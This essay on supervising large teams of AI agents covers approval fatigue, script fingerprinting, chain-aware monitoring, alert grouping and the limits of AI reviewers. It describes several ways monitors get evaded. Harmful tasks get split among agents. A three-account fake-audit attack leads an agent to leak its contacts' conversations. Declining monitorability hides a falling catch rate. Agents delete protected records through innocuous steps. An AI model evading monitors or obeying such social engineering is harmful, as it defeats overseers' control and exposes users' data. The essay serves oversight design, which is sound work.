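An agent stops working while it waits for permission, so the reviewer is under pressure to answer quickly. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask once every two hours, and one request in 500 should be refused. The reviewer then gets 500 requests an hour. Spending a minute on each to find the one to refuse would take more than eight hours, while approving them all would keep the whole team working and be right 99.8% of the time.

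Approval fatigue sets in when people approve requests out of habit because nearly every earlier one was fine. It resembles alarm fatigue in process plants, except that an ignored alarm leaves a trace, while the log doesn't distinguish a hasty approval from a careful one.

An operator therefore can't learn much about a reviewer from a high approval rate. In the example, a careful reviewer approves 99.8% of requests and a careless one approves 100%. The operator can tell them apart by planting some requests that should be refused, or by checking how long each decision took, since someone who approves a 200-line script after two seconds has not read it.

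The best remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. If 2% of the 500 hourly requests concern irreversible actions, sending only those to a person leaves ten an hour, or six minutes each. Fixed rules can settle many of the others in advance, for example by letting agents delete anything in the test copy of the database. Those actions still go through the automatic check before they run.

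A person can also approve several related steps at once, as long as the approval covers only those steps. The software can store a fingerprint of the approved script, like the one that detects a changed payment request, and request approval again if an agent edits the script. Otherwise, a person who approves a script that copies a table may unknowingly permit a later version that deletes the table.

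A request should also state what the action will do and whether the affected data is backed up. A reviewer who sees only "May I run script 14 as planned?" is likely to say yes without learning that the script deletes 48,000 customer records from a table with no backup. The software should take these facts from the database rather than from the agent's summary, since the agent may not know that the backup is missing. If nobody answers, the action should stay on hold, because automatic approval after ten minutes gives no protection when the reviewers are busiest.

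### How ordinary messages hide a harmful step

A monitor that reads one message or command at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually, which can happen even when no agent intends it.

1. A helper lists the tables that no program has read for a year.
2. A second helper copies the list to the shared board under the heading "unused tables".
3. A third helper tidies the board and changes the heading to "tables to remove".
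4. A fourth helper adds the tables to script 14.
5. The agent that runs scripts puts script 14 on the schedule.

One of the tables contains records the company must keep by law, though nobody reads them unless an inspector asks. No agent decided to delete those records. The decisive step was adding the new heading, which looked like tidying. By the time the script is ready, its author can say only that the tables were on the board. Microsoft Research likewise found that information can pass through chains of unaware agents, which makes its source hard to trace from any one agent.

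Reading the five messages together gives a monitor much more evidence than reading any one of them alone. Suppose one in 1,000 chains that end in a delete command is harmful, and each message is three times as likely to appear in a harmful chain as in a harmless one. A single message raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Five such messages multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability to about 20%. The real gain would be smaller, because messages in the same chain are not independent evidence, but it could still be enough to justify human review.

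The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has, such as being easy to monitor. In its example, the GTG-1002 incident, Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful tasks among agents. Ordinary division of labour splits tasks in much the same way, so it can also hide an accident from monitoring.

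Some tools now look across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one that Anthropic released for public testing in November. It flags misuse of Claude that no single request would reveal, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Because it is designed to find misuse, it may not detect five well-meaning helpers deleting a legal archive.

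### What to show the reviewers

Reviewers can trace a harmful chain only if the log links its parts. The recorded causes of each message should include any shared-board entries the agent read, and the software should keep earlier versions of those entries. A reviewer who opens an alert about script 14 can then go back through "tables to remove" and "unused tables" to the request for disk space. If an agent read 30 entries before acting, each is a possible cause, so the display should start with those that mention the same table.

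The same records make it possible to group alerts by cause. Suppose somebody renames a folder, and commands from 600 agents now look like attempts to open a forbidden one. A reviewer needs only one entry for all 600 alerts. But one of those commands might be a real attempt to open a forbidden folder, and a reviewer who reads five of the 600 at random has less than a 1% chance of seeing it. So the entry should show which commands differ from the rest, with the most severe at the top.

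Some problems show up only in totals for the whole team. If software normally blocks 1,000 commands an hour and the blocks occur independently, the total typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, by chance. A rise to 1,150 is then very unlikely to be chance, but nobody reading individual records would notice it because it adds only one block for every seven agents. Real blocks often come in bursts, so an operator should set the alert limit from past logs rather than from this formula. Other useful team-wide measures are the reply factor, the number of open important requests and the number of messages between agents that are supposed to work separately, which should be zero.

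In another of Microsoft Research's tests, one attacker used three accounts to send an agent messages within eight seconds about an audit that did not exist. The messages were worded differently, and each named the other two accounts as fellow auditors. The agent replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with and a summary of each conversation. Each message could pass for a routine enquiry, but a count of new contacts would have shown three strangers writing to the same agent almost at once.

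Alerts also draw reviewers towards the busiest agents. Reviewers can check on the others by reading a random sample of periods without alerts. A team of 1,000 agents that runs all day produces 24,000 agent-hours. If reviewers read 30 randomly chosen agent-hours without alerts each day and find nothing wrong in ten days, probably fewer than 1% of such hours contain a problem. That could still mean up to 240 a day, so sampling is unlikely to find a single bad act. It works better for common failures that the monitor misses, such as agents that stopped working or programs that stopped logging.

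Finally, agents need a channel for alerting people to danger that routine messages cannot fill. The lead should not be the only route, since its inbox may be full or the report may be about the lead. Software can require the form for important requests and reject status updates. The reports still need some sorting. If each of 1,000 agents sent one mistaken report a week, about six would arrive every hour, and reading them at five minutes each would take one person half an hour. Grouping reports about the same danger reduces that number and keeps the channel open to every agent.

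### Can AI reviewers replace human attention?

Some argue that AI reviewers remove the limit of human attention, because models can read everything and people need to judge only what the models pass on. Others argue that people cannot meaningfully follow a swarm of agents, so nobody should run one. Much of the disagreement depends on error rates. Suppose a person can handle 12 alerts an hour, and the agents and the monitor behave as in the earlier example.

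| What reaches the person | Agents that one person can supervise |
|---|---|
| Every alert from the monitor | 12 |
| Alerts after a second check that passes on 30% of false ones | 40 |
| Alerts after a second check that passes on 1% of false ones | 1,030 |

One person can review a team of 1,000 agents if the second check is good, but the same job takes 25 people if that check shares the monitor's mistakes. The table leaves out the serious actions that both checks let through. These never reach the reviewers, so adding more reviewers won't catch them.

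The optimistic view holds only if AI reviewers catch nearly all serious actions, raise few false alarms and keep doing both as the agents change. The searches and the 1,000-agent run show that models can do the reading, but provide less evidence of how much they miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

AISI's other publications from December 2026 give a reason to doubt that today's catch rates will last. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Whether this works depends on properties of the agent under review as well as on the reviewer. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in pre-release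 tests of models that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A falling catch rate is hard to notice from the alerts. If the monitor's catch rate dropped from 90% to 60%, alerts would go from 1,001.8 an hour to 1,001.2. With the second check, the share of serious actions that people see would fall from 81% to 54%, but their screens would look the same. An operator therefore has to repeat the planted tests whenever the agents or the monitor move to a new model.

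Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, also argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. This is a reason to improve detection. It supports a ban on large teams only if safe operation requires that a person can follow the work, and if neither containment nor automatic checks of the results can compensate when nobody can.

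Those assumptions are weak for the mathematics run. Nobody needed to follow two billion tokens of work to know whether the proof was correct, and the agents had no internet access they could use to harm anyone. The assumptions are much stronger for a team that handles live customer records, sends messages to the public or changes its own monitoring. People should decide what they can supervise by comparing how many irreversible actions a team can take in an hour with how many of those a person has time to examine, rather than by counting agents. By that standard, the migration team of 20 agents may need more human attention than 1,000 agents in closed sandboxes. If nobody is available to supervise the migration team, it should work on a copy of the database until somebody is.
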